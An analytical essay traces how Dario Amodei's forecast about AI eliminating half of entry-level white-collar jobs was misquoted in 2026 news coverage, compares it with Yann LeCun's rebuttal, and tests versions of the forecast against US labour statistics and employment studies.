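No reporter has explained where the phrase came from, so any account of how it entered the coverage has to be inferred from the published texts. Most likely, somebody first mistook the caption for a quotation. Video posts on X often begin with the speaker's name followed by a claim, which a hurried reporter can mistake for a transcript. Someone at MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East seems to have done so.

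The list was then cut to its first item, tech jobs. The best evidence is the magazine's own article, which gives the full list in its third paragraph but only tech jobs in its first. The writer needed a short phrase for the forecast in the opening, and "50% of all tech jobs" was already a complete phrase at the start of the sentence, so the writer used it without "all."

This cut removed three of the four items in the list but made the forecast sound bigger, because "entry-level" came after the tech jobs and was removed too. If the list had begun with "entry-level lawyers", the same cut would have left a forecast about half of entry-level lawyers, which is much narrower than what Amodei predicted.

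In the last stage of coverage, outlets rewrote existing news articles. A rewriter usually works from the article rather than the video, so anything the first reporter left out is lost unless the rewriter already knows it. Career Ahead shortened LeCun's words in the same way as Amodei's. LeCun replied, "It's still wrong, destructive, and dangerous", but the site quotes him as calling the forecast "destructive and dangerous", leaving out "wrong".

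These steps explain the magazine's wording well and Business Today's less well. Business Today doesn't quote the caption, and its verb, "could eliminate", is much closer to Axios's wording than to "will be completely wiped out". Its reporters may have taken the reference to tech jobs from the caption and the verb from memory. They may also have misremembered the list of threatened fields in the Axios column, since they mention Amodei's complaint about "sugar-coating" from the same passage.

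LeCun was reacting to a post on X, and if its caption did mention all tech jobs, Business Today was right to mention them too when explaining his reaction. Its sentence would have been accurate if it had attributed the claim to the X user who wrote the caption. The reporters were also working fast, and LeCun's rebuke was the news, with the forecast as background. They still included the correct version of the forecast, so there is little reason to think they meant to mislead anyone.

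But the defence doesn't help people who read only the first paragraph, and it doesn't apply to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East or Career Ahead, which don't give the correct version anywhere. Business Today gives the original figure in its eighth paragraph, but even a careful reader who got that far couldn't tell that it was the original and that the figure at the top distorted it.

### The missing date

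None of the reports in the table gives a date for Amodei's forecast. Telecomlive and The Times of India place it in a recent television interview, but the Fox interview was probably almost eleven months old and the *60 Minutes* interview five months old. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East opens by saying that LeCun spoke out "following" Amodei's remarks, which suggests a quick exchange. Further down, it reports that a user told LeCun the clip was six months old, but the opening doesn't reflect this.

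Business Today handled this better, referring to Amodei's "earlier remarks" in the second paragraph and reporting the user's objection that the interview was an older one. Those details showed readers that the forecast wasn't new, but not how old it was.

The Miami Herald's writer merged two interviews. The story credits Fox News with Amodei's remark that most people "are unaware that this is about to happen", which Axios had printed in May 2025, though he may have said it to both. In the story's list of key figures, the share of jobs comes from Axios and the period of one to five years from Fox. On Fox, however, Amodei gave that period for when big effects would start, not for when half of the jobs would be gone. The combination is right only because Axios printed the same period for the job losses.

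A missing date matters more for this forecast than for most, because readers can't tell which years "within one to five years" covers without a starting point. Someone who believed in April 2026 that Amodei had just spoken wouldn't expect the losses before April 2027. But when LeCun posted, the one-year mark after the Axios column was less than six weeks away. Readers who knew this could already have asked whether the faster version of the forecast was coming true.

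### The Fox interview as news in May 2026

On 19 May, a month after LeCun's posts, the Indian news agency ANI sent out a report on the Fox interview, and several outlets published the text that morning. Punjab Kesari's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of “serious employment crisis”* (2026) is timestamped 10:22 AM. Lokmat Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"* (2026) followed three minutes later.

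The agency didn't say when Amodei had given the interview, so readers wouldn't have known from the story that it was probably a year old.

ANI's report was still more accurate than the "tech jobs" reports in April. New Kerala's *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Will Replace Entry-Level Jobs, Trigger Employment Crisis* (2026) prints it in full. Most of the text is Amodei's own words, so ANI had little to paraphrase. The quotations give no share of jobs, and ANI didn't add one. They also include Amodei's worry, missing from almost every shorter version, that the pipeline for early-stage office work would "contract and dry up". This describes companies hiring fewer beginners, not necessarily dismissing anyone.

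The outlets' own headlines and summaries again changed Amodei's wording. New Kerala's headline turned his worry into a statement that AI "will" replace entry-level jobs. Asianet Newsable's *AI could trigger 'serious employment crisis', warns Anthropic CEO* (2026) begins with a summary that shortens his list of finance, consulting and tech to finance and tech. A similar cut probably produced "50% of tech jobs" in April, but this one kept "entry-level" because the word came before the list.

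The Free Press Journal paraphrased more freely. It reported that AI could wipe out "a significant chunk of entry-level white-collar jobs" within one to five years. Amodei had given that range for when big effects would start, but the paper applied it to the losses themselves. It also changed his statement on Fox that nobody could stop the AI bus to "this train has left the station".

The old interview also gave readers an outdated idea of what Amodei thought AI could do. Open Magazine's *AI Could Replace Entry-Level Jobs Soon, Warns Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, which credits ANI for part of its material, quotes him saying AI is "now" probably at the level of a smart college student. The Free Press Journal replaced "now" with "today". By January 2026, Amodei was writing that AI might be more capable than everyone within a year or two. Readers who took the interview as current would have thought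 he was less impressed by AI in May than in January.

ANI's report had left out the date of the Fox interview, but by November a wrong date had appeared. Ishtiaque (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs*, wrote on the cryptocurrency site Brave New Coin that Fox had published the interview "on May 19, 2026". That is the date of ANI's report, and he most likely got it from there or from someone who had.

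His article shows other signs of drawing on several sources. The headline omits "entry-level", but the first sentence includes it, stating that AI could "disrupt" half of those jobs. Amodei used "disrupt" in his January essay, while "wipe out" in the headline comes from Axios and the quotations come from Fox. Ishtiaque links the word "warning" to a post on X, so the old forecast again reached a news site at least partly through social media.

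### Other versions, from May to November

LeCun attacked the forecasts again in an Axios interview in early May, and this time the reporters who followed it up didn't have a caption to work from. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, kept the forecast to half of entry-level white-collar work. A day later, the telecoms trade magazine Capacity also kept "entry-level" in *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026), but added a 20 percent job-loss prediction. The magazine probably took that number from LeCun's remarks to Axios, since Amodei's own 20 percent was for unemployment.

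The largest version of the forecast in a news headline appeared in June and came from another critic, Jensen Huang. Beneath the headline *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026), the Pakistani newspaper The News International reported that Huang found the idea of AI wiping out "half of all jobs" ridiculous. Only "ridiculous" is in quotation marks, so "half of all jobs" may be the newspaper's summary and not Huang's phrase. But Huang had already said Amodei believed everyone would lose their jobs, and critics have an obvious reason to prefer a version that is easier to ridicule.

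In China, 金融界 published its machine-written summary of the exchange between LeCun and Amodei on 4 July, eleven weeks after LeCun's first post, and called the argument recent. It credited the story to the Economic Observer, a Chinese business newspaper. Unlike most of the April reports, it correctly said that the interview was from the previous year and that X users had started sharing it again.

The Chinese version of Amodei's sentence lists junior lawyers, consultants, finance workers and "some technical posts" (部分技术岗位). It moves tech from the front of the list to the back and changes "all" to "some". The newspaper's reporter or the software may have made the change. It could be a deliberate correction by someone who knew the original forecast, or a more cautious way of saying that AI wouldn't replace everyone in tech.

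Although the Chinese summary softened the claim about tech, it exaggerated the claim about other white-collar work. It lists the professions only as examples and says that a considerable part of white-collar work in general, perhaps even 50 percent, may be replaced. The headline states more simply that 50 percent of white-collar posts may be replaced in one to five years. The word "junior" is missing, and since most office workers aren't beginners, half of all white-collar jobs is far more than half of the entry-level ones.

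The Chinese summary also changed what LeCun wrote. In it, he first argues that technology has never caused long-term mass unemployment, calls Amodei's claim alarmist, and gives his advice about economists only after other users object. In fact, he gave that advice first and made the historical argument in a later reply. The summary puts its versions of both men's words in quotation marks, so neither quotation is reliable evidence of what they said.

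Later the same month, Fortune (2026) summarized the forecast well in an article about an essay by Anthropic's head of economics. The article cited Axios as the source, dated the forecast to May 2025, and included both the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. These details fit in one sentence, so lack of space does not justify omitting the date or the words "entry-level".

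The sentence Damian Player posted in April, which mentions no tech jobs, was still circulating in the autumn. Mark (2026), in *Recent college graduates just had their worst September since 2014*, quoted it in the title of a blog post on 2 October and credited it to Amodei. The title capitalizes "Lawyers", "Consultants" and "Finance Professionals", as the headline of Ganguly's April article does, so it very probably goes back to the same text. The post opens with a link to X and pairs the sentence with recent news about graduates, which makes the forecast look recent too.

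None of these writers from June onwards repeated the claim about all tech jobs. They more often dropped "entry-level" from a headline or treated an old statement as new. On 25 November, Puri (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* that AI could replace "growing numbers" of entry-level white-collar workers. Amodei used the phrase "serious employment crisis" in the Fox interview, but he said only that we "may" have one and gave no date. Puri's headline puts the crisis within five years, which a reader at the time would count from November 2026.

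## What each version predicts, and what the job figures show

Tech jobs are a small part of the economy, so if half of them disappeared, American unemployment would rise to about 6 percent, well short of the 10 to 20 percent Amodei warned of. Losing half of all entry-level white-collar jobs probably wouldn't raise unemployment to 10 percent on its own either. "Half of all tech jobs" sounds worse than "half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" because it includes people with twenty years' experience.

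The calculations below assume that he meant the United States, as the Miami Herald did.

### Who is in each group

Most tech workers aren't beginners. Data USA's *Computer & mathematical occupations* puts the workforce in these occupations at 6.05 million in 2024, with an average age of about 41. Workers aged 25 to 29 made up 14 percent and those aged 20 to 24 a smaller share, so fewer than 28 percent were under 30, apart from a few teenagers.

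Most entry-level office workers don't work in tech, either. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 percent of American employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025*. Office and administrative support makes up 11.4 percent, and business and finance 6.8 percent.

The April reports said Amodei expected half of tech jobs to go. If one tech worker in five is a beginner, as in the software team of ten described earlier, that is five times as severe as his actual forecast for tech. The reports would also have wrongly reassured a first-year associate at a law firm, because his forecast covered entry-level jobs in law too.

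### Unemployment if half of tech jobs went

A simple formula gives the effect on unemployment:

New unemployment rate = present rate + (jobs lost × share of those workers who stay unemployed) ÷ labour force

In November 2026 the labour force was 170.5 million and 6.87 million people were unemployed, a rate of 4.0 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

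The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), one of two official counts of computing jobs, is based on a survey of employers. It gives 4.83 million computer jobs in May 2025, the month of the Axios column. If half of those jobs, 2.41 million, disappeared and all the workers kept looking but none found another job, the unemployment rate would rise 1.4 percentage points to 5.4 percent.

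The employer survey leaves out the self-employed. The household survey, which asks people about their own work, includes them and gives a larger number. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* shows 6.94 million people in the labour force for computer and mathematical occupations, of whom 228,000 were unemployed and 6.71 million were working. Losing half of those 6.71 million jobs would bring the national unemployment rate to 6.0 percent, or to 5.0 percent if half of the displaced workers found other work. Losing all of them would bring it to only 8.0 percent.

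These results assume that a tech job is a computing occupation, not any job at a technology company, and that employment in these occupations is still close to its 2025 level. They also assume that nobody who loses a job stops looking for work, which would lower the unemployment rate, and that there are no knock-on losses, such as restaurants closing because laid-off engineers have stopped eating out. This last assumption is the most likely to make the results too low, but unemployment would reach 10 percent only if each lost tech job led to the loss of two other jobs.

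### How many entry-level jobs the unemployment forecast needs

At 10 percent unemployment, about 17.05 million Americans would be out of work, 10.2 million more than now. If those 10.2 million are half of all entry-level white-collar workers, there must be 20.4 million entry-level white-collar jobs to begin with. For unemployment to reach 20 percent, there would have to be 54.5 million such jobs. Both figures hold only if everyone who loses a job stays unemployed. If half of them found other work, even 10 percent unemployment would require 40.7 million such jobs.

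The share of displaced workers who stay unemployed matters as much as the number of jobs lost, and Amodei is pessimistic about it. Tawil (2026), in *The AI Labor Debate*, quotes him as saying he would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully replacing the lost ones.

Age again has to stand in for career stage. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' 2025 employment figures, about 6.4 million workers under 25 and another 20.1 million aged 25 to 34 had white-collar jobs, counted here as management, professional and office support work. This definition is rough, since it includes nurses and teachers and leaves out sales staff.

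To find 20.4 million entry-level workers, you would have to count everyone under 25 and 70 percent of those aged 25 to 34, or roughly everybody up to 31. Some people are still beginners at 31, but most have been working for years. The total is even harder to reach if white-collar work is defined more narrowly as management, business and finance, computing and office support. Those fields have about 45 million jobs across all ages, and nearly half of them would have to be entry-level.

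The table applies the formula to several groups. The row for workers under 27 assumes that the 25-to-34 group is evenly spread by age.

| Group that loses half its jobs | Jobs now | Jobs lost | Unemployment if all stay unemployed | Unemployment if half do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer occupations, employer survey | 4.8 million | 2.4 million | 5.4% | 4.7% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations, household survey | 6.7 million | 3.4 million | 6.0% | 5.0% |
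| White-collar workers under 25 | 6.4 million | 3.2 million | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| White-collar workers under 27 | 10.4 million | 5.2 million | 7.1% | 5.6% |
| White-collar workers under 35 | 26.5 million | 13.2 million | 11.8% | 7.9% |

If "entry-level" means under 25, the two versions of the forecast cover about the same number of jobs. If it includes workers even two years older, the entry-level version clearly covers more. The second reading seems more natural, because many people start office careers at 25 or 26 after a further degree or a career change. So the all-tech-jobs version covers more levels of seniority but probably fewer jobs.

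Neither version alone would produce 10 percent unemployment. The entry-level version would do so only if "entry-level" were defined very broadly, if the initial losses led to many others, or if experienced workers lost jobs too. Amodei may well have had the last of these in mind, since he told CNN that AI would get better at what everyone does. If so, his unemployment forecast did not follow only from his entry-level one, which is unclear in the Axios sentence because it joins the two with just an "and".

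### What would count as a lost job

The forecast could come true in several senses, and some are much easier to satisfy than others.

The strictest test is whether employers have dismissed people because of AI. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, in which about 3 percent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 9 percent said AI had helped them to a promotion or other advancement. Three percent of everyone in work would be nearly 5 million people, but that figure rests on fewer than 40 respondents, who may not have known why they were let go. *New college grad unemployment will spike to 35% in 2 years* (Munis, 2026) cites a survey in which finance chiefs expected a much smaller effect in 2026, the loss of about 502,000 roles, or 0.4 percent of the total. That is about a twentieth of the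 10.2 million needed for 10 percent unemployment.

Layoffs are too narrow a test of what Axios described, though, because in that account companies stop opening new jobs before they lay anyone off. Jobs that never opened leave no record, so researchers have to estimate how many there would have been without AI, usually by comparing workers whose jobs AI can do with workers whose jobs it can't.

The loosest test of the forecast is whether AI can do workers' tasks. Tawil describes research estimating that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, could speed up more than half of the tasks for over 46 percent of workers, if likely supporting software is counted. If automated tasks counted as eliminated jobs, the forecast would have been close to true before Amodei made it. The word "disrupt" in his January 2026 essay might allow this reading. But Tawil also quotes him, apparently from the same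 essay, as writing that AI "could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs", and workers aren't displaced if they keep their jobs.

If the entry-level version is right, by May 2030 there will be about half as many entry-level white-collar jobs as there would have been without AI. A fair test would therefore count both dismissals and posts that never opened. The all-tech-jobs version is easier to check, because total employment in computing would have to fall by about half. The official unemployment rate is enough to test the unemployment forecast, except that it leaves out people who have given up looking for work.

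### Unemployment after eighteen months

The one-year mark after the Axios column fell on 28 May 2026. Unemployment was 4.2 percent in June, so the fastest version of the forecast didn't happen, though Amodei had said only that it could. In early December 2026, the five-year limit was still three and a half years away. Counting from his January 2026 essay, even the one-year mark was still to come.

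Unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent a year later, whereas the forecast was for a rise. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that the rate among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree fell from 2.9 to 2.4 percent.

Unemployment fell over the year because the labour force shrank by a million, though the Bureau's annual update of its population estimates may account for some of that. The number of people in work also fell, by about 123,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, says that the latest monthly decline in unemployment happened for "the wrong reason", as thousands of workers left the labour force. If AI discouraged young people from looking for work, the unemployment rate might not show it.

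But there are too few such people to change the conclusion. In November, 5.5 million Americans wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Including all of them, whatever their reasons, brings the unemployment rate to about 7 percent.

### Tech jobs so far

Nothing suggests that tech employment is on course to fall by half. Unemployment in computer and mathematical occupations averaged 3.3 percent in 2025, one percentage point below the rate for all workers. *Tech hiring lifts national job growth*, from the industry trade association CompTIA, puts the unemployment rate for tech occupations at 3.1 percent in May, most likely May 2026, and counts nearly 587,000 active job postings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that jobs for software developers, quality assurance analysts and testers will grow by 10 percent between 2025 and 2035, though this is also a forecast and no better as evidence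 than Amodei's.

The official count of computing jobs would be slow to show a collapse. The May 2025 figures combine six rounds of surveys going back to November 2022, so a sudden change in the kinds of workers companies employ would take several years to appear in full.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence for the entry-level version comes from the payroll study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They use anonymised records from ADP, which handles pay for one in six American workers, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026). They rank occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, divide them into five groups, and compare employment in the two most exposed groups with employment in the other three.

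*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) summarises the August 2026 revision, which has data through June. Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. There is no comparable gap for experienced workers.

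Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11 percent in exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. If November 2022 is set at 100, the two groups are now at 89 and 110. The first is about 19 percent lower than the second, which doesn't mean that 19 percent of the jobs have gone. If some young people moved from exposed occupations to the others, that would widen the gap by lowering the first number and raising the second.

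Several of the findings fit what Amodei told Axios. The gap comes mainly from companies hiring fewer young people, with little sign of more departures. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so the study is better evidence for a forecast about junior office workers than for one about tech.

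The size fits less well. The gap was 15 percent in July 2025, so it widened by four points in eleven months. At that pace it would be about 36 percent by May 2030, which is large but less than half. AI progress may speed up, and the study covers only exposed occupations, so this figure illustrates scale and is not a prediction.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues are cautious about the cause and call their results descriptive. They acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They also find no evidence of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed occupations, according to *[US] Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*.

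Unemployment among recent graduates was 5.6 percent in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford. But Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in unemployment in the summer of 2026, when a new class was looking for work. They used the government's household survey to compare graduates aged 22 to 25 with graduates of the same age in earlier summers, with older graduates and with young people without degrees. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively searching raised the unemployment rate by nearly two points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

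The two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't get a programming job and takes one in a less exposed occupation adds to the gap in the payroll study. But Fairlie and Wu would count her as employed, so she doesn't raise the unemployment rate, even though she has lost something, perhaps a better career.

### Peter McCrory's analysis

In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on X arguing that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. He drew on official statistics and eighteen months of the company's research into how people use Claude. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports his main test, which compared workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. He found that unemployment had not worsened in the first group relative to the second.

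He also found that no occupation in the Labor Department's database has all of its tasks handled by Claude. He thinks AI still needs people to direct it and catch its mistakes, and that it helps experts more than novices. Peregian Digital Hub's *Why AI adoption hasn't yet moved the US labour market* (2026), a summary of the essay, adds that layoffs were at pre-pandemic levels and that workers weren't changing occupations any faster than before.

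Lichtenberg also reports that McCrory doubts AI will have noticeably raised unemployment within a year. If he is right, unemployment will still be low in July 2027, more than two years into Amodei's five-year window, and would have to reach 10 percent within the following three years. That isn't impossible, and McCrory accepts that AI that speeds up its own development could change the outlook.

McCrory's main test is poorly suited to the entry-level version, however. The household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and doesn't appear in either of his groups. He acknowledges that hiring of young workers in exposed jobs has weakened, but thinks it is hard to separate AI's effect from those of the post-pandemic slowdown, higher interest rates and remote work.

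Lichtenberg concludes that the data undermine the size and timing of Amodei's original scenario. That is right about unemployment in the first year, but it is too early to say whether it is right about entry-level jobs by 2030. The weak hiring that McCrory concedes is what one would expect to see first if Amodei were right.

### Amodei's statements in May and June 2026

By this time Amodei was describing the future of work differently. His January essay had repeated the 50 percent figure, so Munis was not quite right to report in March that he had shied away from specific predictions since the Axios interview. The bigger change came on 5 May, when he shared the stage with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, at an Anthropic event for the finance industry in New York.

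"If you automate 90% of the job," he said there, "then everyone does the 10% of the job." The remaining tenth fills the working day, and each person becomes about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, connects this with the Jevons paradox, a Victorian economist's observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes legal work cheap, people may buy so much more of it that lawyers stay busy.

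The argument depends on how much more legal work clients buy. If each lawyer can do ten times as much work, demand must also grow tenfold for every lawyer to keep a job. If demand only triples, three in ten lawyers can do all the work. Amodei offered the argument as a reason for hope but gave no estimate of demand. He did not withdraw his forecast, and he warned in the same conversation that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause "this big disruption".

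In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that there is a "decent possibility" that AI will cause "significant enduring job loss" whatever anyone does, and that this may be intrinsic to the technology. He said he had warned about job losses so that policymakers and companies could prepare, and he proposed wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and, if the demand for labour falls permanently, long-term income support.

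Lichtenberg calls this a re-escalation. The passage is more pessimistic than the May remarks, and "enduring" goes beyond the Axios sentence, which included nothing about how long the unemployment would last. But it is much harder to test, because it contains no share of jobs, unemployment rate or date. "Decent possibility" is about as strong as the original "could".

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, the policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay, sets out what the government should do if unemployment is roughly 5 percent, 10 percent or at unprecedented levels. These are scenarios to plan for, and Anthropic doesn't say how likely it thinks each one is. The 10 percent scenario matches the bottom of Amodei's 2025 range. Unemployment in November 2026 was one percentage point below the mildest scenario.

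## Which version LeCun's argument answers

LeCun was most likely arguing against Amodei's general view that AI will affect work differently from earlier technologies. The caption about tech jobs prompted his first post, but he never discussed its claim. If his historical argument is right, AI won't cause lasting mass unemployment, but it could still eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, or half of tech jobs.

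### What he was rebutting

The best evidence that LeCun was answering the caption is the timing. He was commenting on the post that carried it, and "Dario is wrong" sounds like a reaction to something he had just seen. Little else in his posts fits the caption, since he mentions none of its details and the long-term mass unemployment he denies isn't in the caption as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East printed it.

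The interview in the clip is a slightly better candidate, if LeCun watched it. If the clip came from *60 Minutes*, it may have included Amodei's worry that AI's impact would be broader and faster than that of earlier technology, which is close to what LeCun later denied. If it came from Fox News, it may have included Amodei's remark about a "serious employment crisis". But LeCun quotes neither remark. When a user told him the clip was six months old, he answered that "it" was still wrong, so he evidently didn't care which interview the claim came from.

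LeCun's denial of mass unemployment corresponds to the half of the 2025 forecast that the caption left out, which predicted unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. There are some signs that he already knew that forecast. It had been in the news for almost eleven months, he had been attacking Anthropic's warnings since at least November 2025, and a study by one of the economists he recommended cites it. By "still wrong" he may have meant that he had rejected the claim before, or only that six months hadn't made it true. The strongest sign is that in May he attacked a figure of 20 percent, which isn't in the caption but is the top of Amodei's unemployment range. But he could have learned of that figure in the two weeks after his first post, and he never mentions entry-level jobs.

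The evidence best supports reading LeCun's argument as an answer to Amodei's general thesis. "People like Dario present it as qualitatively different from previous revolutions," LeCun wrote. "It's not." This is the only reply in which he states Amodei's view before rejecting it. He was responding to a user who had just raised the difference between AI and earlier technologies, but his first post was already about "the effects of technological revolutions on the labor market". Two days later he used the same phrase to dismiss Geoffrey Hinton, who had nothing to do with the clip. He seems to have been rejecting a view that he thought several AI researchers shared.

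LeCun may well have read the caption, remembered the older warnings and answered the idea behind both. He didn't need to know the exact forecast to do that, which would explain why he never checked it.

### What his historical argument rules out

LeCun argues that technology has never caused long-term mass unemployment, so AI won't either. His conclusion is about unemployment across the whole economy over a long period, and it gives little indication of how many jobs any one field will lose.

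LeCun's argument is compatible with the loss of half of all tech jobs. He accepts that technology has "displaced or eliminated" professions, so he can't use history to rule out one profession losing half its jobs. Even if none of the tech workers who lost their jobs found other work, national unemployment would be only about 6 percent.

The loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs is harder to reconcile with LeCun's account. He wrote that professions had disappeared "progressively", and he conceded only "temporary shifts in some jobs". If half of the junior posts in law, finance, consulting and administration disappeared by 2030, the change would be neither gradual nor confined to a few jobs. LeCun would presumably reject that forecast, but his argument doesn't refute it, because graduates who settle for other work don't count as unemployed.

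LeCun's argument contradicts the unemployment forecast only if unemployment stays high, and the Axios sentence doesn't specify how long it would last. Suppose the rate reached 15 percent in 2029 and was back at 5 percent by 2033. Amodei's forecast would have come true, but LeCun could still say that technology had never caused long-term mass unemployment, since he doesn't say how many years count as long-term.

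LeCun's "never" also covers few technological revolutions, and the usual examples are steam, electricity and computers. These are good evidence about the next one only if it resembles them, and Amodei says it doesn't.

### Amodei's reasons for thinking AI is different

Amodei had answered this kind of argument in "The Adolescence of Technology", almost three months before LeCun made it. His first point is that AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did, so workers have less time to retrain and new industries have less time to grow. This suggests a painful transition, which is consistent with LeCun's argument from history.

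Amodei's next reason is the breadth of work AI could do. Ojha's *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI* describes the essay as an attempt to work out what changes when machines can rival human intellectual labour across many fields. Law, consulting and finance require similar abilities in beginners, so a graduate who can't find a job in one can normally try another, unless AI takes over the junior work in all of them at once. This argument applies most directly to the entry-level version of the forecast, because it explains why losses spread over many professions would be worse than the same number in one.

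The essay's claim that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans" contradicts LeCun most directly. Lichtenberg (2026) quotes the phrase in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. Machines used to take over particular tasks, and displaced workers moved to jobs that machines couldn't do. Amodei expects AI to be good at the new jobs as well. He also fears that it will displace people by cognitive ability rather than profession. Retraining wouldn't help them, and they would become a lasting underclass, in long-term unemployment or something close to it.

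If AI can replace people in nearly any job, LeCun's historical precedents are not much of a guide, because no earlier machine could do that. Otherwise, they are still relevant. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what AI will be able to do, and economists have no special knowledge of that. In April LeCun denied that AI was different from earlier machines but gave no reason.

In May, Amodei sounded closer to LeCun. Besides the Jevons paradox, he cited Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits its speed. In a mostly automated job, the slowest part is the one left to a human, so people who can do it would be in demand. But a general substitute for human labour would leave no such part. Amodei can hold both views if he thinks the need for a human is temporary. Lichtenberg reasonably concludes from Amodei's caveat about speed that the new demand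 may come too late for workers who lose their jobs.

### LeCun's interviews in May and October

In the Axios interview published on 4 May, LeCun supported his view by saying that AI tools are "still not very good at reasoning" and won't lead to human-level AI "for quite a while". This answers the claim about a general substitute, and he knows the subject well. But AI's reasoning has improved a great deal since May, so the point has less force now.

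He also said that new technologies have historically taken 15 years to deliver their promised productivity gains. Axios doesn't report when he would start counting. If the 15 years began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022, they would end in late 2037, more than seven years after Amodei's forecast period ends. This is LeCun's only argument that bears on Amodei's timeframe of one to five years. It is less reassuring for beginners than it seems, because a company can stop hiring juniors as soon as it expects AI to do their work, long before productivity rises.

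LeCun came closest to answering the entry-level version of the forecast when he advised teenagers to go to college, arguing that AI will increase demand for educated people. That advice makes sense only if graduates can find a first job. Angelo connects the advice to entry-level jobs, reporting that LeCun didn't want fears about them to put students off the field they enjoy.

LeCun attacked only one number, the 20 percent of jobs that AI would supposedly erase, an idea he called "ridiculously stupid". Amodei's 20 percent was an unemployment rate, which leaves out anyone who loses a job and finds another, and includes people already out of work.

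The table shows how much the two can differ. It starts from US figures for November 2026, when about 163.6 million people were employed, and assumes nobody leaves the labour force.

| Jobs erased | Share of those workers who find other work | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (32.7 million) | None | 23.2% |
| 20% (32.7 million) | Half | 13.6% |
| 20% (32.7 million) | All | 4.0% |
| 17% (27.2 million) | None | 20.0% |
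| 33% (54.5 million) | Half | 20.0% |

According to Axios, LeCun's reason was that some roles will disappear but new ones will emerge. In the table's third row, employers cut 20 percent of jobs, new jobs replace them and unemployment doesn't change. So his reason counts against 20 percent unemployment but not against the loss of 20 percent of jobs, which is the idea Axios says he called stupid. Axios quotes only the insult directly, so he may have been talking about unemployment and Axios may have paraphrased him loosely.

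By October LeCun was criticising Amodei over something else. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling Amodei "completely deluded". He was talking about effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with AI's risks to humanity, and about Amodei's sympathy for Open Philanthropy, a funder with ties to it. Fortune's summary lists the interview's subjects as rogue AI incidents, effective altruism and LeCun's new company. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026), published by The Next Web, covers the same subjects. Jobs aren't among them, so "deluded" didn't refer to the jobs forecast.

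In that interview, LeCun said it was "incredibly destructive" for Amodei and Sam Altman to tell people that AI could kill everyone. He had called the jobs claim "destructive" in April and fears of extinction "extremely destructive" in May. He has objected to frightening the public with each of these predictions, which is another reason to doubt that the exact wording of the jobs forecast mattered much to him.

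### Whether AI leaders are qualified to judge

LeCun's advice to ignore AI leaders on jobs is separate from his historical argument. It would give people a reason not to rely on Amodei's forecast, but it can't show that the forecast is false.

LeCun is right about part of the subject. How quickly companies adopt AI, what happens to wages and which new jobs appear are questions for labour economics, and running an AI company doesn't qualify anyone to answer them. Amodei made a similar point in July 2025, when he said he was far less confident about society's response than about the technology. One user fairly replied to LeCun that Amodei "probably had a lot of contacts across many industries", and his customers may tell him which work they hope to automate. But a company's hopes when it buys software are a poor guide to how many people it will employ three years later.

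A forecast about AI and jobs also depends on what AI will be able to do, and economists have to rely on people like Amodei and LeCun for that. LeCun's advice works best if AI is an ordinary technology, because economists then have relevant precedents to study, but whether AI is ordinary is the point in dispute.

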